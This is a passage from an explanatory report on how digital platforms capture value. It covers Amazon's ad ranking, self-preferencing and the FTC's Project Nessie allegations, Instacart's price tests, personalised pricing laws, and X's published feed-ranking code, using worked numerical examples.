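| Total surplus | $10 | $9 |

Amazon gains $2.30 and the shopper loses $3. Unlike the lower pay in the cleaning example, the sponsored result also reduces the total gain, because the shopper ends up with a cable she likes less.

The theory depends on shoppers continuing to trust the top results. In Boleslavsky and colleagues' model, by contrast, the shopper knows that a secret ranking always favours the more profitable product, so she ignores the order. In *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato apply the theory to Amazon. They argue that people rely on the platform's ranking to make decisions and may therefore keep clicking on inferior advertisements that it puts first. Sellers then have to pay to be seen at all. The paper defines a dominant platform as one that can disregard what it knows about its products and users and still make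 a profit.

The documents in the FTC's first suit fit this account, although the FTC chose them to make its case. Amazon executives wrote that it was "almost impossible for high quality, helpful organic content to win" against barely relevant advertisements. Employees called irrelevant advertisements "defects", and the FTC says that Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, told his executives to accept more of them because the extra advertising was worth billions.

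In its defence, Amazon argues that organic ranking is also biased, because products that had sold well for years collected the reviews and clicks that kept them on top, and good new products could not break through. It gives the example of portable chargers, which were advertised to people searching for charging cables. A shopper who would value the sponsored product at $20 and the organic one at $15 would gain $8 from the sponsored product, compared with $6 from the organic one.

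This makes a simple test of the theory hard to interpret. A researcher can check whether sponsored products cost more than the organic results they push down, or how high they rank in Amazon's own organic results. But a low organic rank might mean that a product is poor or that it is new. Amazon reports that shoppers are 58% more likely to see advertisements they would consider clicking on than if it ranked advertisements by bid alone. This figure compares advertisements only with other advertisements, so it doesn't measure the shopper's loss, which depends on the organic result that the advertisement displaced.

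For the same reason, a steering loss is harder to measure than a take rate. Uber can calculate its share of a fare from its own accounts, but the $3 loss in the table depends on a cable the shopper did not buy and how much she would have liked it. Amazon's accounts don't contain this information, and the shopper doesn't know it. Even Amazon could only estimate an average loss, by showing different pages to different people and using their purchases to infer how much they value each product.

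O'Reilly and colleagues want regulators to make platforms publish the operating metrics they use to allocate attention. These metrics could show how much of the page Amazon gives to advertisements and how that has changed. An outsider could then see whether Amazon had moved towards the right-hand column, though the metrics would not measure how much shoppers lose.

### Does Amazon favour its own brands?

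Amazon also earns money by selling its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, next to those of the companies that pay it fees. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the results they saw while shopping. Amazon's brands ranked higher than products that looked similar in the data. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the one sellers get by paying to sponsor a product.

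This does not prove favouritism. Researchers can compare price, rating and delivery speed, but shoppers may like Amazon's brands for reasons missing from the data, and a fair ranking would then put those brands higher. Researchers can also compare sales at equal ranks. If Amazon's cable sells less in fifth place than other cables do in fifth place, it is probably ranked too high.

In *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, Waldfogel studied over 8 million search results from 22 of Amazon's national sites. Among products with similar basic characteristics, Amazon's own ranked 24 positions better on average, a large gap compared with those of 142 other popular brands. Changes over time are more informative than such a gap, because shoppers' tastes rarely shift overnight. His later version, *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny* (2024),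 found that Amazon's advantage fell sharply in October 2023, by more than ten positions worldwide, while other major brands stayed where they were.

The European Union had named Amazon a "gatekeeper", a platform subject to special rules, in September 2023, and the FTC had sued it that month. The timing suggests that Amazon changed its ranking in response, though it could be a coincidence. About three quarters of the fall came from Amazon including fewer of its own products in the results, although it still sold them. A seller watching only its own position could not have told whether its rank rose because of this change or because it had a good month.

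Amazon's brands can also appear as advertisements. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) examined the related items that Amazon recommends to shoppers and found Amazon's own batteries an average of 520 times among sponsored recommendations and 46 times among organic ones. Any brand that advertised heavily would show a similar pattern, but Amazon pays itself when it wins one of its own ad auctions, so its real cost is only what the losing bidder would have paid.

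*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) describes a field experiment that hid Amazon's brands from people shopping on the site. The shoppers bought products that were similar to Amazon's in most measurable ways. They did not search harder and were no more likely to shop elsewhere.

Farronato and colleagues then used the data to model shoppers' choices and estimate gains and losses in money. In the model, removing Amazon's brands would make shoppers worse off, by more than 10% of their surplus in some product categories and much less in others. The researchers concluded that moving the brands down the page would not help shoppers either, because some people prefer these brands and benefit from finding them easily.

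This experiment is the best evidence available on harm to shoppers, and it suggests that Amazon does not harm them much by favouring its own brands. It does not settle whether competing sellers lose, since a demoted battery maker loses sales even if shoppers are content with the substitute. The experiment also did not remove advertisements, which get more prominence than Amazon's brands and are central to the attention-rent theory.

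### Penalties for selling more cheaply elsewhere

The FTC's main claim in its 2023 suit is that Amazon's software constantly searches other online stores, and that when it finds a seller's product at a lower price, Amazon takes that seller out of the Buy Box, pushes its listing down the search results or hides its price. Until 2019, Amazon's American contracts openly banned sellers from charging less elsewhere. The FTC says the software has since enforced much the same rule.

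Suppose a seller wants to keep $12 an item. If Amazon's fees take 40% of the price, the seller must charge $20 there. On its own website, where costs take 10%, it could charge $13.33, but then it would risk losing the Buy Box and, with it, most of its Amazon sales. So it charges $20 in both places. A shopper who never uses Amazon then pays $6.67 more because of Amazon's fees, and she couldn't learn this from the seller's website.

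Amazon says that it declines to feature bad deals, and that an FTC victory would force it to feature higher prices. The argument has merit, since shoppers who press "Buy Now" benefit if Amazon screens out offers that cost more than the same item elsewhere. But this screening lowers prices only if sellers respond by cutting their prices on Amazon, and it raises prices if they respond by charging more everywhere else. Which response is more common is a factual question, though sellers' high fees on Amazon make price increases elsewhere more likely.

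*Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that the FTC and the states estimate Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Like the loss in the cable example, this figure depends on an unobserved alternative, here the prices sellers would have charged without the rules.

### Project Nessie

Project Nessie was a pricing system for the goods that Amazon sells itself. The FTC alleges that it ran from 2015 to 2019 solely to raise prices. Amazon's pricing software usually matched the lowest price at other online stores to the penny. Tests in the early 2010s showed that some of these stores were also matching Amazon, and that they often followed when it raised a price. According to the FTC, Nessie predicted how likely the cheapest store was to follow an increase on each product, raised the price where that was likely, and kept it there once the other store had followed.

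To see why the prediction was useful, suppose Amazon and a rival both sell a toaster for $20, and each toaster costs Amazon $16.

| | Amazon's weekly sales | Amazon's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $20 | 100 | $400 |
| Amazon charges $22 and the rival follows | 95 | $570 |
| Amazon charges $22 and the rival stays at $20 | 40 | $240 |

Amazon gains $170 a week from a price rise if its rival raises its price too, and loses $160 a week if the rival does not. If the rival follows half the time, Amazon's average gain is $5 a week. If Amazon can pick out products on which rivals follow nine times in ten, its average gain is $137 a week.

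Even a careful shopper would not have noticed, because she could check the rival's store, find the same $22, and conclude that Amazon's price was competitive. Amazon did not need an agreement with the rival, because the rival's own software matched Amazon's price.

The FTC says Nessie earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit. Amazon's internal estimate for 2018 alone was $334 million, including nearly $57 million from books, according to the complaint passage in ABC 17 News' *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion*. The $1 billion is Amazon's alleged profit, though the headline presents it as the cost to shoppers. In the toaster example, Amazon's profit rises by $170, but its remaining customers pay $190 more, and the rival's customers also pay more. If Nessie worked as the FTC alleges, shoppers probably lost more than Amazon gained.

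The FTC also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off when the press and public were paying more attention to its prices, and back on afterwards. If so, secrecy was part of how the system worked. Amazon has paused Nessie, but the FTC says the company could restart it at any time.

Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" its pricing tool Nessie. Amazon spokesman Tim Doyle told Search Engine Land that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels. He said that it ran for a few years on some products and that Amazon scrapped it because it did not work as intended. According to ITIF (2023), a think tank that opposes the FTC's suit, Amazon said in court that Nessie matched the second-lowest competitor's price instead of the lowest, for certain products and a limited time. ITIF argues that the FTC cannot fairly attack Amazon both for matching the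 lowest price and for declining to match it.

Even by Amazon's account, Nessie raised some prices. If rival stores charge $18 and $22, switching from the lowest to the second-lowest price raises Amazon's price by $4. Amazon and the FTC disagree about why Nessie raised prices and what happened next. If the $18 store was selling at a loss to clear its stock, declining to match its price is ordinary business. If Amazon chose the product because it expected that store to move up to $22, the FTC is right about the purpose. Amazon's records of how it selected the products should show which explanation is correct. The FTC quotes Amazon calling Nessie "an incredible success", which is hard to reconcile with a tool that failed, unless Amazon was judging it by a different goal.

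### The state of the case

In the autumn of 2024, Judge John Chun in Seattle let the FTC's 2023 suit proceed but dismissed a few of the states' claims, Fortune (2024) reported. He held that the FTC had plausibly alleged that Nessie broke Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2024). He did not find that Nessie raised prices, because at that stage a judge takes the alleged facts as true and decides only whether they would be illegal. He also declined to consider Amazon's argument that its penalties for sellers keep prices low, which has to wait for evidence.

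Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the FTC asked the judge in its case against Amazon to assume that the company had used auto-deleting Signal messages to hide the purpose of its pricing rules. Amazon denied hiding anything. In July the judge ordered Amazon to hand over several documents it had withheld as confidential legal advice.

The trial was due in October 2026 but is now set for 29 March 2027, without a jury. Both sides responded to each other's main pretrial requests on 25 November, and their final replies are due on 23 December. The March date is in doubt. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that a California judge called the planned January start of a separate state trial unrealistic, and that Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether the later trials must move too.

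## Personalised and tested prices for shoppers

Shoppers can compare a product's price across stores, but it is much harder for them to find out that a store is offering someone else a lower price. In September 2025 volunteers checked for this on Instacart, a platform for ordering groceries from American supermarkets, by filling identical baskets at the same time and comparing the prices on their screens.

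Two shoppers may see different prices for several reasons. In a random price test, software randomly assigns shoppers to groups and shows each group a different price to learn how price affects sales. Demand-based prices rise when a product or service is scarce, as Uber's do at busy times. In personalised pricing, a company sets a shopper's price using data about her, such as her past purchases or location. Critics call this surveillance pricing, a term Schwartz (2026) uses in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

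Ride-hailing companies and airlines openly charge more when demand is high, and Instacart has admitted to random price tests. There is much less evidence on how many companies use personalised pricing, although plenty of software can do it.

### The same groceries at the same time

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes an investigation of Instacart prices that the think tank ran with the testing organisation Consumer Reports and the non-profit newsroom More Perfect Union. The investigators ran five tests, each at a single Safeway or Target store. Volunteers joined a video call, selected the store on Instacart, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets and took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. For one test, the volunteers sat together in a conference room in Washington, so their locations could not explain any price differences. The results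 looked similar to those of the other tests.

The investigators received data from 437 people and could use 193 of the records. About 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five. On those items the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway cost anything from $3.99 to $4.79. The differences were smaller for whole baskets:

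| Store | Lowest basket total | Highest basket total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

A quarter of the items had the same price for everyone, and shoppers who paid more for one item sometimes paid less for another. One volunteer had the cheapest basket but the highest price for peanut butter.

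Most volunteers belonged to a group whose members all saw the same price for each item. In Saint Paul, seven groups covered nearly everyone. Random assignment to a few price lists would produce this pattern. The investigators also found no statistically significant link between prices and the volunteers' age, race, gender, income or, in some tests, past use of Instacart. But with 193 records spread over five stores, they could easily have missed a weak link, and volunteers who had just opened an account had no purchase history for Instacart to use. The results support Instacart's claim that the tests were random but do not prove it.

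The most widely quoted figure, that the tests could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, is the weakest. The investigators calculated it by applying their average gap between baskets, 7%, to the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a household spends on groceries each year. A family would lose that much only if it always landed in the most expensive group, and only compared with a family that always landed in the cheapest. Under random assignment, a family would probably land in different groups over the year.

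The lowest price is also a poor benchmark for judging whether a test raised prices. At the Seattle Safeway, a box of crackers cost $4.89 for 62% of volunteers, $4.69 for 22%, $4.31 for 8% and $3.99 for 8%, an average of $4.73. Instacart told the investigators that most customers see the standard price. If that price was $4.89, the test lowered the average by 16 cents. If it was $4.31, the test raised the average by 42 cents. The volunteers could not see the price from before the test, so the investigation shows that shoppers paid different prices but not that they paid more overall.

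### Who set the prices

The tests ran on Eversight, pricing software from a company that Instacart bought in 2022 for $59 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Instacart shuts down dynamic AI pricing experiments following scrutiny of its tests* (2025). Instacart told retailers that Eversight could raise their sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit from each additional sale by 2% to 5%. It also told them that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that the price changes were "negligible".

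Instacart says that retailers set their own prices on its platform and that only ten of them ran tests. It says the tests show retailers which products would sell more at lower prices, so that they can cut those prices for everyone. The tests also show which products would sell almost as well at higher prices. If a small price increase sharply reduces sales of cereal but not of frozen peas, a profit-seeking grocer will make cereal cheaper and peas more expensive. Shoppers could gain or lose overall, but someone who buys only peas would lose.

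Target was an exception. It told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices shown there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added an amount to cover its own costs, and had been testing how much to add. If Target's public prices were the same for every volunteer, the $6.04 gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets in North Canton came entirely from differences in the amount Instacart added. Instacart says it posts each retailer's pricing policy, so customers can see when prices may be higher than in the store. But to find out how much Instacart had added, a shopper would have had to look up every item at Target.

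The Safeway screenshots do not show how the supermarket and Instacart divided the money from higher prices. Safeway did not answer the investigators' questions.

This opacity comes from secrecy. A random test doesn't require a model of the shopper, because someone chooses the prices and the software assigns each shopper to a group at random. Instacart could have told each volunteer which group she was in and what the others were paying.

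### After the investigation

Consumer Reports published the findings on 9 December 2025, and on 22 December Instacart ended all item price tests. The company said two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store would now see the same prices. Retailers can still set different prices for different stores.

Even without price tests, discounts can lead shoppers to pay different amounts for the same product. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, retailers and food brands may still test promotions on Instacart's shoppers. Instacart had told the investigators that brands "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts. If one shopper gets a dollar off a $5 box of cereal and another doesn't, one pays $4 and the other pays $5, just as they would if the listed prices were different.

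The tests had already found that shoppers could see different discounts on the same item at the same price. Every volunteer at one Washington Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59, depending on the volunteer. Nobody lost money directly, but the bargain looked better to some shoppers than to others.

### How a personal price moves surplus

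Suppose an online shop sells a lamp that costs it $6. Ann would pay up to $20 for the lamp and Ben up to $12. The table compares two single prices with two kinds of personal price.

| | Everyone pays $12 | Everyone pays $20 | Exact personal prices | Estimated personal prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann pays | $12 | $20 | $20 | $17 |
| Ben pays | $12 | Does not buy | $12 | $10 |
| Shop's profit | $12 | $14 | $20 | $15 |
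| Shoppers' surplus | $8 | $0 | $0 | $5 |
| Total surplus | $20 | $14 | $20 | $20 |

If the shop knew exactly what each shopper would pay, it would charge that amount and take the whole surplus. Ben would get a lamp he could not afford at $20, but he would pay $12, which is all it is worth to him. The Sling's *The Perils of Personalized Pricing* uses a similar example, with eggs, to argue that personalised pricing probably just moves money from shoppers to companies.

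CCIA's *Personalized Pricing Is Good, Actually* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, replies that real shops have to guess what each shopper will pay. A shop that guesses slightly too high loses the whole sale, so it has reason to price below its best guess, as in the last column. Whether personal prices harm shoppers depends on what the shop would otherwise have charged. Ann and Ben together gain $5 compared with a single price of $20, but they lose $3 compared with a single price of $12, with Ann losing $5 and Ben gaining $2.

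CCIA also argues that a shop cannot charge Ann $17 if a rival down the road sells the lamp for $13, and that food retailers earn only about 2% in net profit. It cites economic models in which rivals that all personalise prices compete harder for each customer, so prices fall. This is a serious objection to The Sling's example, which includes no rival. But competition works best when shoppers can compare prices easily. If prices are personal, Ann can learn only what someone else would pay from a price comparison site or a friend, and she has to visit each shop to learn her own price.

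### The ZipRecruiter experiment

The best evidence about real customers comes from Dubé and Misra's *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), a study of ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs. In 2015 ZipRecruiter charged small firms $99 a month. For about a month, the researchers had it offer each of 7,867 new firms one of ten prices from $19 to $399, chosen at random. Doubling the price to $199 cut sign-ups by only about a quarter, so ZipRecruiter could have been charging far more.

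Before seeing a price, each firm answered questions about its location, the job and the benefits it offered. The researchers turned the answers into 133 variables and trained a model to estimate how price would affect each firm's chance of signing up. They then calculated the most profitable single price, $327, and the most profitable price for each firm. An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue is roughly the same as profit.

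| | Price | Expected revenue per firm | Firms' average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personal prices | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personal prices, capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Without a cap, personal prices raised ZipRecruiter's profit by 19% and cut the firms' total surplus by 25%, although 63% of the firms got a price below $327. The losses were large and fell on a minority of firms that valued the service highly and faced very high prices. Averaged over every firm that saw a price, including the large majority that did not sign up, ZipRecruiter gained $7.56 per firm and the firms lost nearly $24. About a quarter of the personal prices were above $399, the highest price in the experiment, so these figures rely on the model's predictions for untested prices.

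The capped version is more realistic, since ZipRecruiter's managers would not go above $499, partly because they feared higher prices would create ill will. With the cap, profit still rose by 8% and the firms' surplus fell by only 2%. ZipRecruiter then tried capped personal prices on new firms. They brought in $41.59 per firm, compared with $37.79 for a single price of $249, close to what the model had predicted.

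CCIA cites the experiment to show that more than 60% of customers would have paid less than the best single price. It doesn't mention that total surplus fell, or that every personal price was above the $99 ZipRecruiter had been charging, so no firm paid less than before. An earlier version of the paper, *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2021), put total surplus under uncapped personal prices 47% below its level at the old price.

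Dubé and Misra used $327 as their benchmark because they expected a maturing company to find its best single price eventually. ZipRecruiter raised its price soon after the first experiment, but only to $249. Compared with that price, capped personal prices reduced the firms' surplus by 11%.

In ZipRecruiter's pricing experiment, small firms with part-time staff were the most likely to get a low price, and larger firms that offered benefits were the most likely to get a high one. Someone who cares more about small firms could reasonably prefer personalised prices, even though they lower the total benefit to customers. Because ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, the experiment doesn't show how gains and losses would be divided among households buying groceries. The analysis also assumed that rivals would not respond.

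Opacity also helped protect the profit. Dubé and Misra explain that firms were unlikely to lie on the form to get a lower price. ZipRecruiter did not publish its prices, so most firms would not learn that others paid less, and with 133 variables a firm could not work out which answers would help. Lying would also have given a firm worse matches with job applicants.

### What the FTC found

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to hand over information about products that could set prices using personal data. Its chair, Lina Khan, warned that firms "could be exploiting this vast trove of personal information" to charge people more, according to Tom's Guide's *Massive report discovers Instacart charges different prices at the same stores*. Groundwork Collaborative says the preliminary findings, released in January 2025, showed that these intermediaries could set different prices using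 detailed data about individuals.

The FTC found what the software could do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what shops charged. CCIA notes that the examples in the findings included discount codes sent to infrequent or price-sensitive shoppers, and takes this as evidence that the practice lowers prices. The codes do lower prices for the people who get them, but if a shop keeps its list price higher because it can send out codes, its regular customers pay for the discounts. The findings don't show whether shops do this, and the Trump administration shelved the study.

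Instacart's marketing told retailers that they could target offers at shoppers based on how close they were to a competing store, and that its experiments could include age, sex and household income. Instacart says that no personal data went into item prices. Both claims can be true, but only Instacart's records would show whether it kept personal data out of item prices.

### New York's notice

Under New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, many businesses that use personal data to set a price must print this notice beside it: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA."

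The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued in July 2025, arguing that New York's surveillance pricing law forced its members to speak against their will. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the federation called the required notice "misleading and ominous" and said that retailers use customers' data to save them money. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit in October, finding that the notice reasonably served the state's interest in helping consumers understand how companies set prices (Dabo, 2025, *Court rejects retailers bid to block New York surveillance pricing law*).

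The federation appealed, according to MLex's *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling* (2025). In February 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center filed a brief supporting New York (EPIC, 2026). The free-speech question remains open for other states' laws too. In October, Devlin wrote in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (2026) that a newer ruling from the same federal district signals a constitutional test for laws on personalised prices.

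Ann, paying $17 for the lamp, and Ben, paying $10, would see the same notice, so neither could tell from it who gained. The retailers object that it puts a warning on Ben's bargain. Groundwork Collaborative, from the opposite side, objects that Ann can't learn from it whether her data raised the price, which data the shop used, or what she can do about it.

A more useful notice would show the range of prices that other shoppers were offered for the same item that day. Ann would learn that she had paid the most, but not whether the shop would have charged everyone $12 or $20 without personal data. The shop may not know either. It could print an estimate of that single price, but it would have a reason to set the estimate high so that every personal price looked like a discount. The ketchup at the Washington Safeway shows how little a shopper can rely on a crossed-out price.

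The notice also doesn't cover random tests, which use no personal data. If Instacart has described its tests accurately, a shopper who paid $4.79 for eggs that cost someone else $3.99 would have had no right to a warning. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, is not convinced that Instacart complies with the law. In January 2026 she asked the company for its agreements with 14 retailers and brands, and said it had hidden its pricing disclosures behind fine print.

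Even so, an uninformative notice might influence prices. ZipRecruiter capped its prices partly to avoid annoying customers, and the cap removed most of their loss. A company that must print an alarming sentence beside every personal price has a similar reason for restraint, but only if shoppers notice and understand it. *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023) concludes from an experiment that disclosure rules and consumer education work together, and that either alone could leave consumers worse off.

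### The bans of 2026

In 2026, Maryland and Connecticut enacted the first state restrictions on personalised pricing, according to The Sling. Campbell (2026) reported in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* that New York's legislature voted in June to ban the practice and sent the bill to the governor.

In July, New Jersey's governor signed a ban on surveillance pricing for groceries. It applies to personal data that companies collect online or through cameras and sensors in stores, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The state also barred stores from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). In November, New York's city council approved a ban on data-driven pricing that covers services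 as well as goods, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

A ban requires the shop to charge Ann and Ben the same price but doesn't set that price. If the shop settles on $12, Ann saves $5 and Ben pays $2 more. If it settles on $20, Ann pays $3 more and Ben doesn't buy a lamp. CCIA warns that a law against all personalised pricing would largely be a law against discounts. Legislators can limit that problem by exempting some discounts, as a federal bill introduced in 2025 does for loyalty programmes and broad-based offers.

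Partial bans are harder to judge. A Massachusetts bill would stop grocers from personalising prices using biometric data, such as face scans, collected in their stores. Dubé and Misra recalculated ZipRecruiter's prices for 62 combinations of the data it held. In every case, customers did worse than under the best single price, but removing some of the data sometimes made them worse off still, because ZipRecruiter could more easily end up charging a high price to a firm that would have got a low one.

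A ban is also hard to enforce without access to the company's systems. The volunteers' screenshots showed that Instacart's prices varied, but a regulator could not tell from them whether software had chosen the prices at random or had used the shoppers' data. Testers who create many accounts with different histories could find a pattern, if the company uses data that they know how to vary.

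## X's published recommendation code

Regulators usually have to study how a shop sets its prices from outside, because the software is secret. X, the social network called Twitter until July 2023, has published a large part of its software. It released code for its main feed in March 2023 and a rebuilt version in stages in January, May and August 2026. Elon Musk, who owns X, set a demanding test for the first release, writing in a post quoted by Gorilla Sun that outsiders should be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

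### How attention divides between X and its readers

Most readers use X for free, and X sells advertisers space in the feed where those readers spend their time. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called it highly unusual for a technology company to open up a product so central to how it makes money.

The surplus here is attention. X gains the reader's time, which it can use to sell advertising, and the reader gains whatever she judges, on reflection, to have been worth seeing. Suppose she spends 20 minutes a day on a feed that lists the newest posts first, and considers 12 of those minutes well spent. X then moves her to a feed that holds her for 30 minutes, of which she considers 13 well spent. X now has 50% more time in which to show her advertisements, while she spends ten more minutes on the feed and values only one more.

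X's systems record the 30 minutes automatically, but nobody learns about the 13 without asking her.

### From candidate posts to a score

X opens on the For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts the reader follows with posts from strangers. She can switch to a Following feed that contains only the accounts she chose. Twitter said in 2023 that it had to reduce roughly 500 million posts a day to a handful for each person. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide that Musk's AI company published with the code, describes how the rebuilt system does this:

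1. X looks up what the reader recently liked, replied to and shared, and whom she follows.
2. It gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts she follows. To find others, a model turns her history and each post into lists of numbers, and X picks the posts whose numbers best match hers.
3. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and posts from accounts she has blocked or muted.
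4. A neural network of the kind that runs chatbots predicts how likely she is to react to each remaining post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it.
5. X multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the post's score.
6. It adjusts the scores, picks the highest, and makes a final check for spam and violence.

People at X choose the score weights in step 5, whereas the network in step 4 learned its own weights from readers' past behaviour.

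*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, puts the score weights at 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report. These are four of the roughly sixty reactions the system predicts. For example, a reader might follow both a bird photographer and a political columnist who has just posted an insult.

| Reaction | Score weight | Chance for the photo | Points | Chance for the insult | Points |
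|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 | 6% | 0.03 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.04 | 0.4% | 0.08 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.05 |
| Score | | | 0.19 | | 0.36 |

The insult scores higher than the photo because she is more likely to reply to it, although she is much less likely to like it. The reply earns the same points whether she agrees with the columnist or attacks him. If the chance of a report rose to one in a thousand, the insult's score would fall to 0.18 and the photo would come first.

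X's adjustments can also change the order. It multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, so the same insult from a stranger would score 0.27. When the reader and an author follow each other, it raises the reply weight for the author's original posts from 5 to 20. If the photographer follows the reader back, the photo scores 0.34 and ranks above the stranger's insult. When one author has several candidate posts, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and later ones keep less. X may then rearrange the ranked posts to place advertisements next to suitable ones, so advertisers' interests can also affect the order.

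People who had the right numbers still misread them. A claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight on reports, 234, is 468 times the weight on likes, 0.5. But the formula applies these weights to the chance that a particular reader will report or like the post, not to counts of past reports and likes. The chance of a report is usually tiny, so its weight has to be large to have any effect. X added a long comment to its code explaining the mistake. This is what Burrell calls technical illiteracy, and publishing code does not fix it. According to Social Media Today, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, suggested that users give the code and their account data to a chatbot and ask what affects their posts.

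### What X released and what it kept back

The 2023 release covered most of the code for the older system. According to a guide compiled by igorbrigadir, it left out the data, the parameters and settings, the code that retrieves candidate posts, and the safety and advertising components. Twitter said it withheld the training data and trained weights to protect users' safety and privacy. Hello AI lists some of the old score weights, giving about −369 for a reported post and +75 for a reply that the author engaged with.

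PPC Land (2026) reported that in January 2026 Musk promised to publish all the code that recommends ordinary and advertising posts, and to do so again every four weeks. According to Bessi's *xAI* (2026), the code published on 20 January did not include trained weights or any advertising logic. Musk presented the release as a victory for transparency, but researchers told Engadget that it would not help much in understanding how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

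The next major update came 16 weeks later, on 15 May. It added a small trained model and code for placing advertisements in the feed, so that outsiders could run the whole process from retrieval to ranking. xAI's guide explained which reactions had positive and negative score weights, but did not give their values.

In August, X published the score weights and the filters that limit a post's visibility. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to that release, says X still withheld the live model's trained weights, the advertising auction, the instructions for the AI classifiers that label posts, and several cut-off values, which X replaced with 9.99.

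Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that people can run parts of the August code, such as the scoring and ranking, outside X. That lets them study the mechanism, but it does not meet Musk's test. An outsider knows that a reply has a weight of 5 but not whether the live model would estimate a 6% or a 1% chance of a reply to the insult. At 1%, the insult would score 0.11 and rank below the photo.

Some of these omissions are reasonable. Publishing the training data would reveal what people read, liked and reported, and spammers could use the exact cut-offs to stay just below them. Neither reason applies to the rules of the advertising auction, and Google's case shows what a company can do with auction rules it keeps secret.

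Musk promised regular updates to the 2023 code but did not deliver them, according to Social Media Today. In July 2026 he promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that the live system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Without such a check, outsiders have to trust that X runs the code it publishes.

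### What readers said about the two feeds

In February 2023, a month before the first code release, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested the feed from outside the company for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They recruited 806 American adults through an online crowd-working site, all of whom said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

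Each participant installed a browser extension that covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets in their algorithmic feed. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. They then shuffled the two sets together, so participants could not easily tell which feed a tweet came from. For each tweet, participants rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated hostility and their feelings about each political side.

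The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings normally vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Algorithmic feed compared with newest-first feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | | +0.24 |
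| Readers' feelings about the other side | | −0.17 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The researchers expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because Twitter tested how well its feeds brought people back. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Overall, readers liked the algorithm's choices a little better than the newest-first tweets, but for political tweets they preferred the newest-first ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithmic feed made people spend more time on the platform. These results resemble the 30-minute example, since Twitter gained more of readers' time and readers gained little by their own judgement. The match is loose because the survey measured opinions of single tweets, not of time spent.

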